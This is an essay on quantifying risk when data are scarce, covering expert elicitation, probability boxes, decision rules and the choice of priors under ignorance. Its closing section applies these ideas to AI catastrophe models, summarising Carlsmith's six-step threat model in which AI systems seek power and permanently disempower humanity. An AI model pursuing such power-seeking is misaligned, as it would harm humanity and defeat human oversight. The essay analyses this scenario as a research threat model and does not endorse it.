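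With so few seed questions, luck could produce large differences in weight. Researchers check for this by calculating the weights from some of the questions and testing the combined distribution on the others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) report that Colson and Cooke applied this cross-validation in 2017 to 33 professional studies from after 2006. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by informativeness. However, equal weights were more statistically accurate, and performance weights scored higher because they gave narrower distributions. An analyst who mainly fears underestimating a tail may reasonably prefer equal weights.

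Bolger and Rowe published an unfavourable evaluation of the method in 2015. Cooke objected in his reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), that they had used none of the extensive public data on how experts perform.

Independent evidence suggests that credentials are no substitute for testing experts. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, a study of academics' forecasts, full professors were if anything less accurate than assistant professors, and researchers with more citations did no better than others. The average forecast was more accurate than nearly every individual's, and averaging the forecasts of five people greatly improved accuracy. The study supports consulting several people, but it doesn't show that a pool of experts will get the 95th percentile right, because the participants forecast experimental results rather than tail percentiles.

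### What makes a quantity amenable to judgment

Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, treats it as an open question whether a given topic has any experts who can make predictions, since someone can know a great deal about a subject without being able to predict anything in it. In his talk, Morgan considers elicitation safest for matters of fact that depend largely on empirical science and well-validated models. Predictive expertise is more doubtful the more an outcome depends on how individuals and societies behave.

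This is a matter of degree, and some of Morgan's own work is on moderately doubtful questions. He has elicited expert judgments on how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, which is a question of physics, but also on the likely cost of small nuclear reactors, which depends partly on what companies and regulators do.

Cooke's method could settle such cases without arguing about the subject in general. If specialists give accurate ranges for seed questions, they have some predictive ability, and if they all do badly, the analyst learns this before using their answers. The quality of the test depends on how closely the seed questions resemble the target. Last month's monitored releases would be a good test for the plant operators if the month included some spikes, but a much weaker test of estimates for a kind of plant that nobody has built.

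Good seed questions require measurements of similar quantities, which analysts lack when data are truly absent and they need elicitation most. Analysts can still use seed questions from a neighbouring topic, but then have to assume that experts' accuracy on that topic predicts their accuracy on the quantity being elicited.

An assessor applying EPA's chart could first ask whether an observation could, in principle, show the expert to be wrong. The assessor should then find out whether the expert has seen how comparable cases turned out, including the unusual ones. An estimate of a new pump's repair time would probably pass, because an engineer has seen similar pumps fail. A prediction about whether people will be living on a contaminated site in fifty years would probably not pass, because it depends on decisions that others have not yet made and that nobody has a record of predicting.

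A quantity may be unsuitable for expert elicitation even when a decision depends on it. Morgan considers elicitation valuable when a decision can't wait for further research, but he rejects it as a cheap alternative to that research. Someone without predictive expertise can still answer every interview question, and the analyst can fit a lognormal distribution to those answers as easily as to an expert's.

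A quantity may also be only partly suited to expert judgment. The engineer may have good grounds for estimating the median repair time but not the 99th percentile, or may know only that a repair can't take longer than installing a replacement pump. The analyst can then keep the answers the engineer can defend and leave the rest of the distribution unspecified.

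## Using bounds in place of a single distribution

An engineer may be able to defend only a minimum, a maximum and perhaps an average for an input. Ferson and colleagues argue that the engineer need not assume any particular shape for the distribution, because the calculation can start from bounds on it and end with bounds on the result. They regard default shapes such as the triangular as closer to "wishful thinking" than to science. In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) similarly objects that Monte Carlo analysis usually gives no answer until the analyst has either collected a lot of data or made assumptions instead.

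The full title of the joint paper is *Whereof one cannot speak: When input distributions are unknown*. The manuscript is marked as accepted by the journal *Risk Analysis*, but its date is uncertain. The RAMAS website, which hosts the manuscript, dates it to 2003 in a list of papers titled *Uncertainty Analysis*. However, its latest references are from 1995, so the argument is probably older than EPA's 1998 workshop.

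### Probability boxes

A probability box is a pair of cumulative distribution functions between which the unknown function F must lie:

F_low(x) ≤ F(x) ≤ F_high(x) for every x

For any value x, the box gives the lowest and highest possible probability that the quantity is x or less. It also gives the lowest and highest possible value of any percentile.

If the analyst knows only a minimum a and a maximum b, the cumulative distribution function F must be 0 below a and 1 from b upwards, but it can rise in any way between them. The bounds on F form a rectangle, and the uniform distribution is its diagonal. For the leaking containers, which can lose between 0 and 100 percent of their contents, the probability of losing at least half could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, whereas the uniform distribution puts it at 50 percent.

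The factory's records also showed an average loss of 10 percent, which narrows the box considerably. If a share p of the containers lose at least half their contents, they contribute at least 50p percentage points to the average. That contribution can't exceed 10 points, so p can't exceed 20 percent. It is zero if every container loses exactly 10 percent, and 20 percent if a fifth of the containers lose exactly half and the rest lose nothing.

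The same reasoning gives the whole box for a quantity with mean μ:

- For x between a and μ, F(x) is between 0 and (b − μ)/(b − x)
- For x between μ and b, F(x) is between (x − μ)/(x − a) and 1

The first formula comes from putting as much probability as possible at x and the rest at b, as far away as the limits allow, while keeping the mean at μ. If the probability at x is p, then px + (1 − p)b = μ, and solving for p gives the upper bound. The second formula comes from dividing the probability between x and a instead. In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, a 2003 report for Sandia National Laboratories, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues believe that Rowe was the first to publish these bounds, in 1988. No tighter box would include every distribution with the stated limits and mean.

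From the same three facts, maximum entropy gave a 0.7 percent probability of losing at least half. The bounds are 0 and 20 percent, so a probability almost thirty times as high fits the records equally well. The 95th percentile is about 30 percent under maximum entropy but could be anywhere from 5.3 to 100 percent.

A box can contain distributions that contradict the facts used to build it. For example, the right-hand edge of the containers' box is itself a distribution with a mean of 33 percent, although the known mean is 10 percent. An analyst who passes on only the two edges therefore loses information and should record the mean separately.

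### Boxes from other kinds of information

The engineer estimated the pump's repair time as a minimum of 0 hours, a most likely value of 10 and a maximum of 100. If the distribution has a single peak, the probability of a repair longer than 50 hours is between 0 and 56 percent, and the mean is between 5 and 55 hours. The triangular distribution gives 28 percent and 36.7 hours, but much of this apparent precision comes from assuming that the probability density rises and falls in straight lines.

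An analyst who is confident about a distribution's shape but not its parameters can set bounds that enclose every distribution in that family that fits the available information. Suppose the distribution is lognormal, an expert puts its median at 10, and the value 100 lies somewhere between the 80th and 95th percentiles. The mean is then between 27 and 420, and the 99th percentile is between 260 and 5,800.

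Measurements can also produce a box. For the nine invented concentrations, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov method gives 95 percent confidence that the true distribution function lies within 43 percentage points of the empirical one. Up to 43 percent of concentrations could therefore exceed the largest measurement, 27 micrograms per litre.

Analysts can combine facts by keeping only the overlap of their boxes, which is safe but sometimes wider than necessary. If the containers' median loss were 7 percent, the overlap of the mean and median boxes would still allow 20 percent of containers to lose half their contents. Using both facts in one calculation lowers that limit to about 15 percent.

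### Adding and multiplying boxes

Suppose a factory wants to know the total repair time for two machines next year. Machine A will need between 0 and 40 hours, with a median of 10. Machine B will need between 0 and 60 hours, with a median of 20. Each median splits the machine's range into two intervals with a probability of one half each, and adding the endpoints gives four possible ranges for the total:

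| | B needs 0–20 hours | B needs 20–60 hours |
|---|---|---|
| A needs 0–10 hours | 0–30 | 20–70 |
| A needs 10–40 hours | 10–60 | 30–100 |

If the machines are independent, each cell has a probability of 25 percent. Only the bottom right cell allows a total above 70 hours, so the probability of exceeding 70 hours is between 0 and 25 percent. Maximum entropy would spread the probability evenly within each interval and give 9.4 percent.

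If the same shortage of spare parts could delay both repairs, the factory can't assume independence. The probabilities in each row and each column must still total one half, but the bottom right cell can now have any probability from 0 to one half. The upper bound on the chance of exceeding 70 hours therefore doubles to 50 percent.

The analyst can find this upper bound without a table. If 70 is the sum of any two numbers x and y, the total can exceed 70 only if A exceeds x or B exceeds y. Therefore

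P(A + B > 70) ≤ P(A > x) + P(B > y)

Taking x = 10 and y = 60 gives 0.5 + 0. In general, the analyst looks for the split with the smallest sum. To multiply two quantities that can't be negative, the analyst multiplies the endpoints of the intervals and treats the probabilities the same way.

The mean of the total is between 15 and 65 hours whether or not the machines are independent, because dependence doesn't affect the mean of a sum. It does affect the mean of a product, and *Distribution-free risk analysis* gives formulas for means and other moments that require no assumption about dependence.

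Real calculations use many more intervals, following numerical methods that Williamson and Downs published in 1990. When only minimums and maximums are known, these methods reduce to ordinary worst-case arithmetic. Ferson and colleagues use them to add four independent inputs: a lognormal with uncertain parameters, a quantity with a known range and mode, a quantity with six measurements, and a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. The mean of the sum is between 1.4 and 2.3, and the sum is between about 0.5 and 3. They find this uncertainty surprisingly small, although the range for the mean covers more than a third of the range for the sum. They also found that extreme totals could be much more probable than in a maximum entropy calculation.

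The bounds can be wider than necessary if a quantity appears more than once in a formula. If x is between 0 and 1, x(1 − x) can't exceed 0.25, but a program that treats x and 1 − x as unrelated will give an upper bound of 1. Ferson and colleagues also acknowledge that their original algorithms couldn't use a known correlation, so the analyst had to either assume independence or make no assumption about dependence.

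### Applications

Assessors working for EPA used both probability boxes and Monte Carlo analysis to model how much PCB mink take in each day along the contaminated Housatonic River. The inputs included the animals' metabolic rate, the PCB concentration in each kind of prey and the share of time mink spend in the contaminated area.

In engineering, *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) presents a method for dynamic models whose inputs are a mix of ordinary distributions, probability boxes and intervals. If any input is a probability box, the output is one too.

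*Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) extends the approach to inputs with known, partly known or unknown dependence. Its example is a decision about how many imported animals to test for a disease before admitting the herd. The cost of an outbreak has a minimum of 5 million, a mean of 10 million and a maximum of 20 million, so the formulas above give its box. The infection probability has a range and a median, and the accuracy of the test has ordinary distributions.

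If the inputs are independent, the probability of an expected loss above 3 million is between 0 and 47.7 percent. When Iskandar allows any dependence between the test's accuracy and the other two inputs, the upper bound rises to 52.5 percent. This widens the range by only about five percentage points, although he concludes that assumptions about dependence materially affect the results. The range was already very wide because so little is known about the infection probability and the outbreak cost.

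His method also requires a lot of computation, because it divides each input into slices and finds the model's lowest and highest output for every combination of slices. Four inputs with 20 slices each give 160,000 combinations, and 20 inputs with five slices each would give about 95 trillion. Iskandar suggests examining a sample of the combinations, but the error this introduces needs further study.

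### Whether wide bounds are useful

A regulator who learns that a probability is between 0 and 47.7 percent may feel no better informed. Ferson and colleagues concede that the main limitation of their approach may be that it gives only bounds and no specific answer.

Sometimes the bounds are enough. If the factory can tolerate a quarter of its containers losing half their contents, it has nothing to worry about, because the share can't exceed 20 percent. If it can tolerate only 5 percent, the maximum-entropy figure of 0.7 percent suggests that there is no problem, while the box shows that this conclusion depends on the assumed shape. The analyst can then look for facts that would narrow the bounds:

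| What the factory knows about losses | Probability of losing at least half | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 100 percent | 0 to 100% | 50% |
| The same limits and a mean of 10 | 0 to 20% | 0.7% |
| The same limits and mean, and a single peak | 0 to 10% | 0.7% |
| The same limits and mean, and a standard deviation of 10 | 0 to 5.9% | 0.7% |

The last row uses a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability of reaching x to s²/[s² + (x − μ)²], where μ is the mean and s is the standard deviation. Learning the standard deviation reduces the upper bound by more than two-thirds but leaves the maximum-entropy figure almost unchanged, so a manager who sees only "0.7 percent" can't tell whether anyone has measured how much the losses vary.

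This defence of wide bounds is weaker if nobody can find out anything more. The box also doesn't show which of the distributions inside it are more plausible. It includes, for example, one in which a fifth of the containers lose exactly half their contents and the rest lose nothing. An engineer who thinks this absurd can exclude it only by adding another constraint, such as requiring the distribution to have a single peak.

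### Whether the endpoints are reliable

Someone has to choose the numbers that define a box, and those numbers may be wrong. In the Sandia report, Ferson and colleagues warn analysts not to underestimate a range, because the true limit may lie well beyond anything observed so far. The calculated bounds are certain to contain the true answer only if the model is correct and the input boxes contain the true distributions. Iskandar adds that biased evidence can make the bounds misleading even when they look cautious.

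An analyst who is unsure of a number can replace it with an interval. If the containers' average loss is somewhere between 5 and 20 percent, up to 40 percent of them could lose at least half. Choosing the endpoints takes judgement, as it does for a triangular distribution, but an interval doesn't require an assumption about how likely the values between them are.

It also helps to check which inputs affect each bound. Reducing the maximum loss from 100 to 60 percent would not change the 20 percent bound, because that bound depends on the mean, but it would reduce the highest possible 95th percentile from 100 to 60 percent.

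### Making a decision without a single expected value

To choose the option with the lowest expected cost, a manager normally needs one probability for each outcome. If the cost of a leak were proportional to the amount lost, the known average would be enough. But suppose cleanup costs $1,000 if a container loses at least half its contents, and nothing otherwise. Seals cost $60 per container and would prevent nine in ten of these large leaks. Replacing the container with a leakproof one costs $210.

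The table gives the expected cost per container if the probability of a large leak without seals is 0, 0.7 or 20 percent.

| Option | 0% | 0.7% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | $7 | $200 |
| Fit seals | $60 | $61 | $80 |
| Replace | $210 | $210 | $210 |

Interval dominance rules out an option if its lowest expected cost is higher than another option's highest. It rules out replacement, whose lowest expected cost is above $80, the highest for seals. Seals and doing nothing both remain, because their ranges overlap.

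The worst-case rule chooses the option whose highest expected cost is lowest, which here is fitting the seals. An analyst who used the maximum-entropy figure would choose to do nothing. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) calls the rule Γ-maximin because it states the problem in gains, so the rule maximises the lowest expected gain.

Maximality, a third rule, compares options under the same distribution. Suppose another brand of seal works equally well but costs $65. Its expected cost ranges from $65 to $85, which overlaps the first brand's range of $60 to $80, so interval dominance keeps both. Maximality rejects the second brand because its expected cost is $5 higher whatever the probability of a leak.

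These rules answer the objection that a decision requires a single distribution, but the manager has to choose which rule to use. Iskandar says this choice depends on how cautious the decision-maker is and how much ambiguity they will tolerate. The worst-case rule can be costly if the worst distribution is far-fetched. Here the seals are worth buying only if the probability of a large leak is above 6.7 percent, and a manager following the rule would buy them without any evidence that the probability is that high.

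Measuring the variation in losses could settle whether to buy the seals. If the standard deviation were 10 percent, the probability of a large leak would be at most 5.9 percent. Doing nothing would then cost at most $59 per container, less than the price of the seals, so interval dominance would rule the seals out.

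## Whether a probability distribution can express ignorance

When an analyst knows only a quantity's limits, the maximum entropy method spreads the probability evenly between them, while a probability box allows any distribution between them. Ferson and colleagues say that the even spread assumes *ceteris paribus* (other things being equal), when the analyst can claim only *ceteris incognitis* (other things being unknown).

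The dispute is much older than risk analysis. Ferson and colleagues note that George Boole rejected the even spread of probability outright in the nineteenth century. They also cite the statistician Ronald Fisher, who thought people had accepted it mostly because they didn't know what else to do.

### The principle of indifference

The even spread comes from the principle of indifference, under which someone who has no reason to prefer any of several possibilities should give them equal probabilities. Norton (2006), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, credits the name to John Maynard Keynes, who also set out many of the principle's problems in 1921.

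The main problem with using a uniform distribution to express ignorance is that the resulting probabilities depend on how someone describes the quantity. Futility Closet's *Bertrand's Paradox* (2017) reprints an example that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889. If someone chooses a number at random between 0 and 100, the probability that it exceeds 50 seems to be 1/2. But the number's square lies between 0 and 10,000, and it exceeds 2,500 exactly when the number exceeds 50. Spreading the probability evenly over the squares gives the same event a probability of 3/4.

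Short lists of possibilities cause the same trouble. In an example Norton takes from Keynes, a man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, so if each is equally probable, the probability that he comes from France is 1/3. If the list is France and the British Isles, that probability becomes 1/2.

The difference can be enormous for a risk analyst. Suppose the analyst knows only that the annual probability p of an accident lies between 0.0001 and 0.5. The analyst could spread belief evenly over p, over its logarithm, or over 1/p, the average number of years between accidents, which lies between 2 and 10,000.

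| Evenly spread quantity | Mean of p | Probability that p exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.25 | 80% |
| Logarithm of p | 0.059 | 19% |
| Average years between accidents | 0.00085 | 0.08% |

The mean in the second row is (0.5 − 0.0001)/ln(0.5/0.0001), and the probability is ln(0.5/0.1)/ln(0.5/0.0001). All three rows are based on the same information, but the highest mean is almost 300 times the lowest.

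Keynes tried to save the principle by restricting it to alternatives that can't be divided into smaller ones of the same kind. For a point on a line, he allowed equal intervals to count as the alternatives. Ramsey (1922), in *Mr Keynes on Probability*, objected that this brings the contradiction back. If a substance's density is between 1 and 3, equal intervals make it as likely to be below 2 as above. The volume of a unit mass is then between 1/3 and 1, and equal intervals of volume make the density as likely to be below 1.5 as above.

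One description may be more natural than the others. Mishra prefers the logarithm when a range is very wide, which would select the second row of the table. This convention is reasonable, but a wide range is not itself evidence that small values are more likely.

Norton uses an old puzzle about wine and water to show that sometimes no description of a problem can be the natural one. A glass contains wine and water, with between half and twice as much water as wine. A uniform distribution over the ratio of water to wine gives a probability of 2/3 that there is more water, while a uniform distribution over the ratio of wine to water gives 1/3. The two descriptions are identical except that the words "wine" and "water" are swapped, so there can be no reason to prefer either. A log-uniform distribution treats both ratios alike and gives 1/2, but Norton points out that infinitely many other distributions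 also treat them alike.

### Splitting an event into steps

Dividing an event into stages can also change its estimated probability. Suppose a disaster at a chemical plant requires n failures, one after another. The probability of the disaster is the probability of the first failure, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. An analyst who knows nothing about these probabilities might give each one a uniform distribution from 0 to 1 and treat them as independent. Each has a mean of 1/2, so the probability of the disaster has a mean of 1/2ⁿ.

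| Number of steps | Mean probability of disaster | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.35% |
| 12 | 0.024% | 0.0009% |

If an engineer gives each step toward a disaster an independent uniform probability between 0 and 1, splitting "the valve fails" into "the valve sticks" and "nobody notices" halves the mean probability of disaster, although nobody has learned anything about the plant. Listing alternative routes to the disaster raises the mean. With six independent routes, each with a uniform probability, the mean probability that at least one leads to disaster is 1 − 1/64, or 98.4 percent.

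Assuming independence makes the effect of adding steps larger. Poor management, for example, might raise all six conditional probabilities together. In the extreme case where all six equal the same unknown number, the mean of their product is 1/7, or 14 percent, instead of 1.6 percent. A seventh step would still lower it to 1/8.

An analyst can avoid the problem by choosing one level of detail and making the others consistent with it. If the disaster's probability is uniformly distributed, the six conditional probabilities can't also be uniform and independent. One consistent choice gives each of them a mean of 2^(−1/6), or about 89 percent. But the analyst still has to decide whether to assign the uniform distribution to the disaster, the six steps or something in between.

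### Years without an event

Data should reduce the influence of a Bayesian prior, but they reduce it less when the event has never happened. An example is an accident that has the same unknown probability p every year, independently of other years, and has not happened in the ten years observed.

If the prior for the annual accident probability p is uniform from 0 to 1, the probability of an accident next year after r accidents in n years is (r + 1)/(n + 2), a formula Laplace made famous as the rule of succession. With no accidents in ten years, it gives 1/12, or 8.3 percent. *An invariant form for the prior probability in estimation problems* (Jeffreys, 1946) proposed a rule for constructing priors that in this case gives a density proportional to 1/√[p(1 − p)]. With that prior, the formula becomes (r + ½)/(n + 1), which gives 4.5 percent.

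| Record | Uniform prior | Jeffreys's prior |
|---|---|---|
| No years | 50% | 50% |
| 10 years, no accidents | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 100 years, no accidents | 0.98% | 0.50% |
| 100 years, 1 accident | 2.0% | 1.5% |

A longer record without accidents lowers both estimates, but one remains about twice the other. A single accident brings them much closer together. With no data, the estimate depends entirely on the prior. Both priors then give 50 percent, but only because they are symmetric around 1/2. If the analyst restricts them to the range from 0.0001 to 0.5, they give 25 and 18 percent.

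Indifference can even prevent learning. An analyst could give equal probability to every possible sequence of quiet and accident years instead of to every value of p. As *the zen of maxent as a generalization of bayes updates* points out, the probability of the next result then remains 1/2 however much data arrives, so even a thousand quiet years would not lower the probability of an accident.

### Jaynes's search for equivalent problems

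The maximum-entropy rule also depends on the description when a quantity is continuous. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, corrected the formula for entropy to

h = −∫ f(x) ln[f(x)/m(x)] dx

The function m is the limiting density. If the analyst approximates a continuous range with many separate points, m describes how closely the points are spaced in each part of the range. When the analyst changes from p to its logarithm, f and m change in the same way, so the result no longer depends on which one the analyst uses. Using the simpler formula for entropy amounts to assuming that m is constant.

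But the analyst needs to know m. If the only other information is a minimum and a maximum, the solution f is proportional to m, so choosing m amounts to choosing f.

Jaynes derives m from the requirement, which is hard to reject, that someone with the same information in two problems should assign the same probabilities in both. The analyst looks for a transformation group, meaning a set of changes that each turn the problem into an equivalent one, and requires the prior to stay the same under all of them.

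His example is the rate λ at which random events occur. Two observers whose watches run at different speeds study the same process, so if one calls the rate λ, the other calls it qλ. Both must give the same probability to the same physical possibility. If both are also completely ignorant of the time scale, they must use the same function f. These two requirements give

f(λ) = q f(qλ)

Setting λ = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so f must be proportional to 1/λ. This is the log-uniform distribution, and this argument justifies it better than the width of the range does.

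Norton doubts that the observers have the same information. If one measures time in minutes and the other in seconds, and both know this, they also know that the numbers in seconds will be sixty times as large as those in minutes. He concedes that this difference may be too small to matter.

The limits cause more difficulty in practice. A density proportional to 1/λ over all positive numbers has an infinite total, so it isn't a probability distribution. Jaynes accepts that nobody is ignorant over an infinite range, and that real problems have limits. The analyst has to choose these limits, and the choice affects the result. For the accident probability, lowering the minimum from one in 10,000 to one in a million reduces the log-uniform mean from 5.9 to 3.8 percent, while the uniform mean stays at 25 percent.

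An annual probability can't exceed 1, so the argument about watches doesn't apply to it directly. Jaynes gives another argument that applies to probabilities. He imagines a crowd whose members hold conflicting beliefs about p and all receive the same evidence. By Bayes's theorem, each person multiplies their odds, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Jaynes calls the crowd completely ignorant if its overall distribution of beliefs is the same afterwards. This requires beliefs to be spread evenly over the logarithm of the odds, which means a density for p proportional to 1/[p(1 − p)]. If p is limited to values between 0.0001 and 0.5, this density has a mean of 7.5 percent and gives a 24 percent chance that p exceeds 0.1.

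Jaynes defends this prior with the example of a chemist who finds an unlabelled jar. If one sample dissolves in water, the chemist concludes that the rest will too, whereas Laplace's rule gives the next sample only a 2/3 chance of dissolving. Jaynes's prior matches the chemist's reasoning because, when all the results so far are the same, it puts almost all the weight on p being 0 or 1.

The same reasoning, applied to ten years without an accident, implies that accidents practically never happen. Jaynes recognised that this isn't always right. He held that the uniform prior is appropriate for someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, because his own prior becomes uniform after one success and one failure. The estimated probability of an accident next year is therefore 8.3 percent if the analyst knows that an accident is possible, and effectively zero if the analyst doesn't.

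If p is given a minimum, the result depends on the minimum chosen. With limits of 0.0001 and 0.5, Jaynes's prior gives a probability of 1.6 percent for next year, and lowering the minimum to 0.000001 reduces that to 0.9 percent. For an event that has never happened, people often disagree about what the minimum should be.

Norton's more fundamental objection is that the more ignorant someone is, the more ways there are to redescribe the problem without changing what they know, and these descriptions can impose contradictory requirements. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and nothing else is known. Replacing x with 1 − x gives an equivalent problem, and so does replacing it with 1 − √(2x − x²), because applying either formula twice returns x. Under the first replacement, the probability that x is below 0.5 must equal the probability that it is above 0.5. Under the second, it must equal the probability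 that x is above 0.134. Both can hold only if x has zero probability of being between 0.134 and 0.5. Repeating the argument for other values leaves no probability anywhere between 0 and 1.

A defender of Jaynes could reject the second formula because nobody would measure anything with it, but judging which descriptions are contrived takes knowledge of the quantity, which the analyst was supposed to lack. According to Norton, Jaynes conceded in 1973 that problems like the wine and water leave so much unspecified that no distribution can meet all the requirements. *Ignorance priors and transformation groups* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from Jaynes's last book, calls translating prior information into a unique prior the "as yet unfinished half of probability theory".

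Jaynes's method works best when the analyst knows which changes to a problem make no difference. A physicist estimating a decay rate may well have that knowledge, but the method does not turn complete ignorance into a distribution.

### Priors that depend on the experiment

Jeffreys's rule avoids having to choose among descriptions. It starts from the model of the data and measures how sharply the probability of the data changes as the unknown parameter θ changes. The measure is the Fisher information:

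I(θ) = the average of [d ln(probability of the data)/dθ]²

The prior density is proportional to √I(θ). For one year with an accident probability of p, the derivative is 1/p if an accident happens and −1/(1 − p) if it doesn't. The average of the squares is 1/p + 1/(1 − p), which equals 1/[p(1 − p)]. The square root of this average is the density used above.

If the analyst switches from θ to another parameter φ, the information becomes I(θ)(dθ/dφ)². Its square root is multiplied by |dθ/dφ|, the same factor that converts a probability density for θ into one for φ, so every range of values keeps its probability. Jeffreys showed that this invariance holds for all transformations of the parameters if the model is smooth enough. If one analyst applies the rule to p and another applies it to log p, they will therefore reach the same conclusions. Reference priors, which the statistician José Bernardo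 introduced in 1979, are designed to let the data contribute as much information as possible. In ordinary problems with one unknown, they are the same as Jeffreys's priors.

The Jeffreys prior depends on how the analyst plans to collect the data, though it is hard to see why the plan should affect anyone's opinion of the plant. Let p be the annual probability of an accident. If the analyst plans to watch the plant for a fixed number of years, the prior density is proportional to 1/√[p(1 − p)]. Watching until the first accident takes 1/p years on average, which multiplies the information by 1/p and makes the density proportional to 1/[p√(1 − p)]. With p restricted to between 0.0001 and 0.5, its prior mean is 18 percent under the first plan and 6.6 percent under the second.

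Defenders can reply that these priors are conventions for reporting what the data show, and that their influence fades as data accumulate. This is a good defence in ordinary statistics, but it offers little to an analyst who has no data and no experiment in mind, because the convention then supplies the entire answer. Relatedly, Norton welcomes the name "reference prior" because, unlike "ignorance prior", it does not imply that the prior represents complete ignorance.

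### Priors as personal beliefs

Subjectivists, such as the statistician Leonard Savage, reject the search for a neutral prior. In their view, a prior represents someone's beliefs and must be coherent, but two people with the same evidence can reasonably have different priors.

This removes the paradoxes. Someone who believes that p has a particular distribution already has an implied belief about its logarithm, so no second calculation can conflict with it. The same is true of splitting. Someone who assigns uniform distributions to the probabilities of two independent steps implies a 15 percent chance that their product exceeds 1/2. If they also claim a uniform distribution for the product, which would make that chance 50 percent, they have contradicted themselves and need to reconsider one of the claims.

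Philosophers with no stake in risk analysis also support the subjectivists. Bas van Fraassen considers it settled that no logical ground, including indifference, can determine a unique probability.

Jaynes strongly objected to using personal probability in applied statistics. He thought it belonged to psychology, because an analysis should use the facts behind people's opinions instead of the opinions themselves. He accepted expert judgement based on such facts, and his example of good evidence is an engineer's judgement of a machine's reliability based on calculated stresses and rates of wear.

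When experts have evidence like that, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, since a careful interviewer asks for reasons as well as numbers. They disagree most when an expert has no such evidence. A subjectivist can still obtain a coherent distribution from that expert, but its coherence gives a regulator no reason to adopt it. Another expert may offer a very different distribution that is equally coherent, and without data neither expert has to revise theirs towards the other's.

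### Giving up the single distribution

Norton notes that subjectivism could also represent ignorance with the whole set of permissible priors. If the evidence favours neither of two outcomes, every permissible prior that favours the first has a counterpart that favours the second in the same way, so the set is neutral even though no single prior in it is. Theories of imprecise probability use such a set, or the bounds it implies, instead of a single distribution.

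Bounds don't change when the same quantity is described differently. If the analyst knows only that p is between 0.0001 and 0.5, the probability that it exceeds 0.1 is anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The answer is the same for the logarithm of p or the average number of years between accidents, because all three descriptions refer to the same event. Splitting p into a product of conditional probabilities has no effect either. If six conditional probabilities can each be anything from 0 to 1, so can their product, which is the same range as for a single step.

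But an analyst who starts with the set of all distributions between 0 and 1 for p, the yearly probability of an accident, may be unable to learn from experience. The set includes one distribution that puts all its probability on p = 0.9 and another that puts it all on p = 0, and ten years without an accident would change neither. After any number of such years, the probability of an accident next year could therefore still be almost anything.

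The statistician Peter Walley's solution is to leave out the priors that respond most slowly to data. In his model, the probability of an accident after n years without one lies between 0 and s/(n + s), where the analyst chooses the number s to set how quickly the bounds respond to data. With no data, the range is 0 to 100 percent. After ten years without an accident, it is 0 to 17 percent if s is 2, and 0 to 9 percent if s is 1. Both ranges contain the 8.3 and 4.5 percent from the two single priors. The model favours no answer at the start, and its range still narrows as data accumulate, but the analyst has to choose s by judgement because the ten years of data don't determine it.

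Norton goes further and argues that complete ignorance can't be represented by probabilities at all. He would give the same degree of belief to every claim that might be either true or false, including "France" and "France or Ireland". This resolves the paradox of the countries, but the analyst can no longer add up the probabilities of separate outcomes or update them with Bayes's theorem. Risk models depend on both rules, and without them the analyst can't calculate an expected loss.

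An analyst who needs an expected loss can still test how much the choice of variable matters by repeating the calculation with an even spread over each of several variables. Suppose a regulator requires another safety system if the annual probability of an accident, p, is above 1 percent. If p lies between 0.0001 and 0.5, even spreads over p, its logarithm and the logarithm of its odds all give means well above 1 percent, but an even spread over the years between accidents gives a mean below 0.1 percent. To dismiss the lower result, the analyst needs a reason to think that accidents hundreds or thousands of years apart are less likely than that spread implies. Such a reason would be evidence about the plant, which the analyst could then use to narrow the range.

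## Where models of AI catastrophe get their inputs

An AI catastrophe model calculates the probability of a disaster caused by artificial intelligence, or the loss to expect from one. Nobody has observed such a disaster, so the analyst is in much the same position as someone estimating the risk of an accident that has never happened. The inputs are mostly of four kinds:

- The probability of a step that happens once or not at all, given that the earlier steps have happened
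- The date when AI systems reach some level of ability
- The rate of a repeated event, such as cyberattacks per year
- The size of the loss, in money or lives

Some models also need an estimate of how well a countermeasure would work.

### Carlsmith's six probabilities

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides one route to existential catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each step a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. The route involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as science and military strategy, make plans, and understand what they could gain from power. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

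| Step | Probability | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | A personal forecast, informed by research at his employer, Open Philanthropy, and by expert opinion |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Planning and strategic awareness probably help with many tasks |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than attractive ones that would seek power | 40% | Developers don't directly control a system's objectives, but testing should reveal many problems |
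| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | Less responsible developers will take the risk, though early warnings may prompt a response |
| They permanently disempower almost everyone | 40% | Damage on that scale falls far short of disempowerment, but the situation would already be dire |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | He had not thought about this step very much |

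The product is about 5 percent. Carlsmith calls his estimates subjective and unstable. He says he gives numbers mainly because they communicate his views better than phrases like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive.

His reasons explain why a probability is fairly high or fairly low, but they don't determine its exact value. The argument for the fifth step would support 30 or 50 percent about as well as 40, and those values would change the total to 3.9 or 6.4 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent without giving new values for the six steps. Modest changes would be enough, such as raising each 65 to 75, the 80 to 92 and each 40 to 46, which gives slightly over 10 percent.

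When Carlsmith entered low and high values for the steps, the total probability ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent. This is a scenario analysis, which runs a model under several sets of assumptions without saying how probable each set is. He also sampled values from distributions, which narrowed the range, but he notes that sampling misses some correlations between the values.

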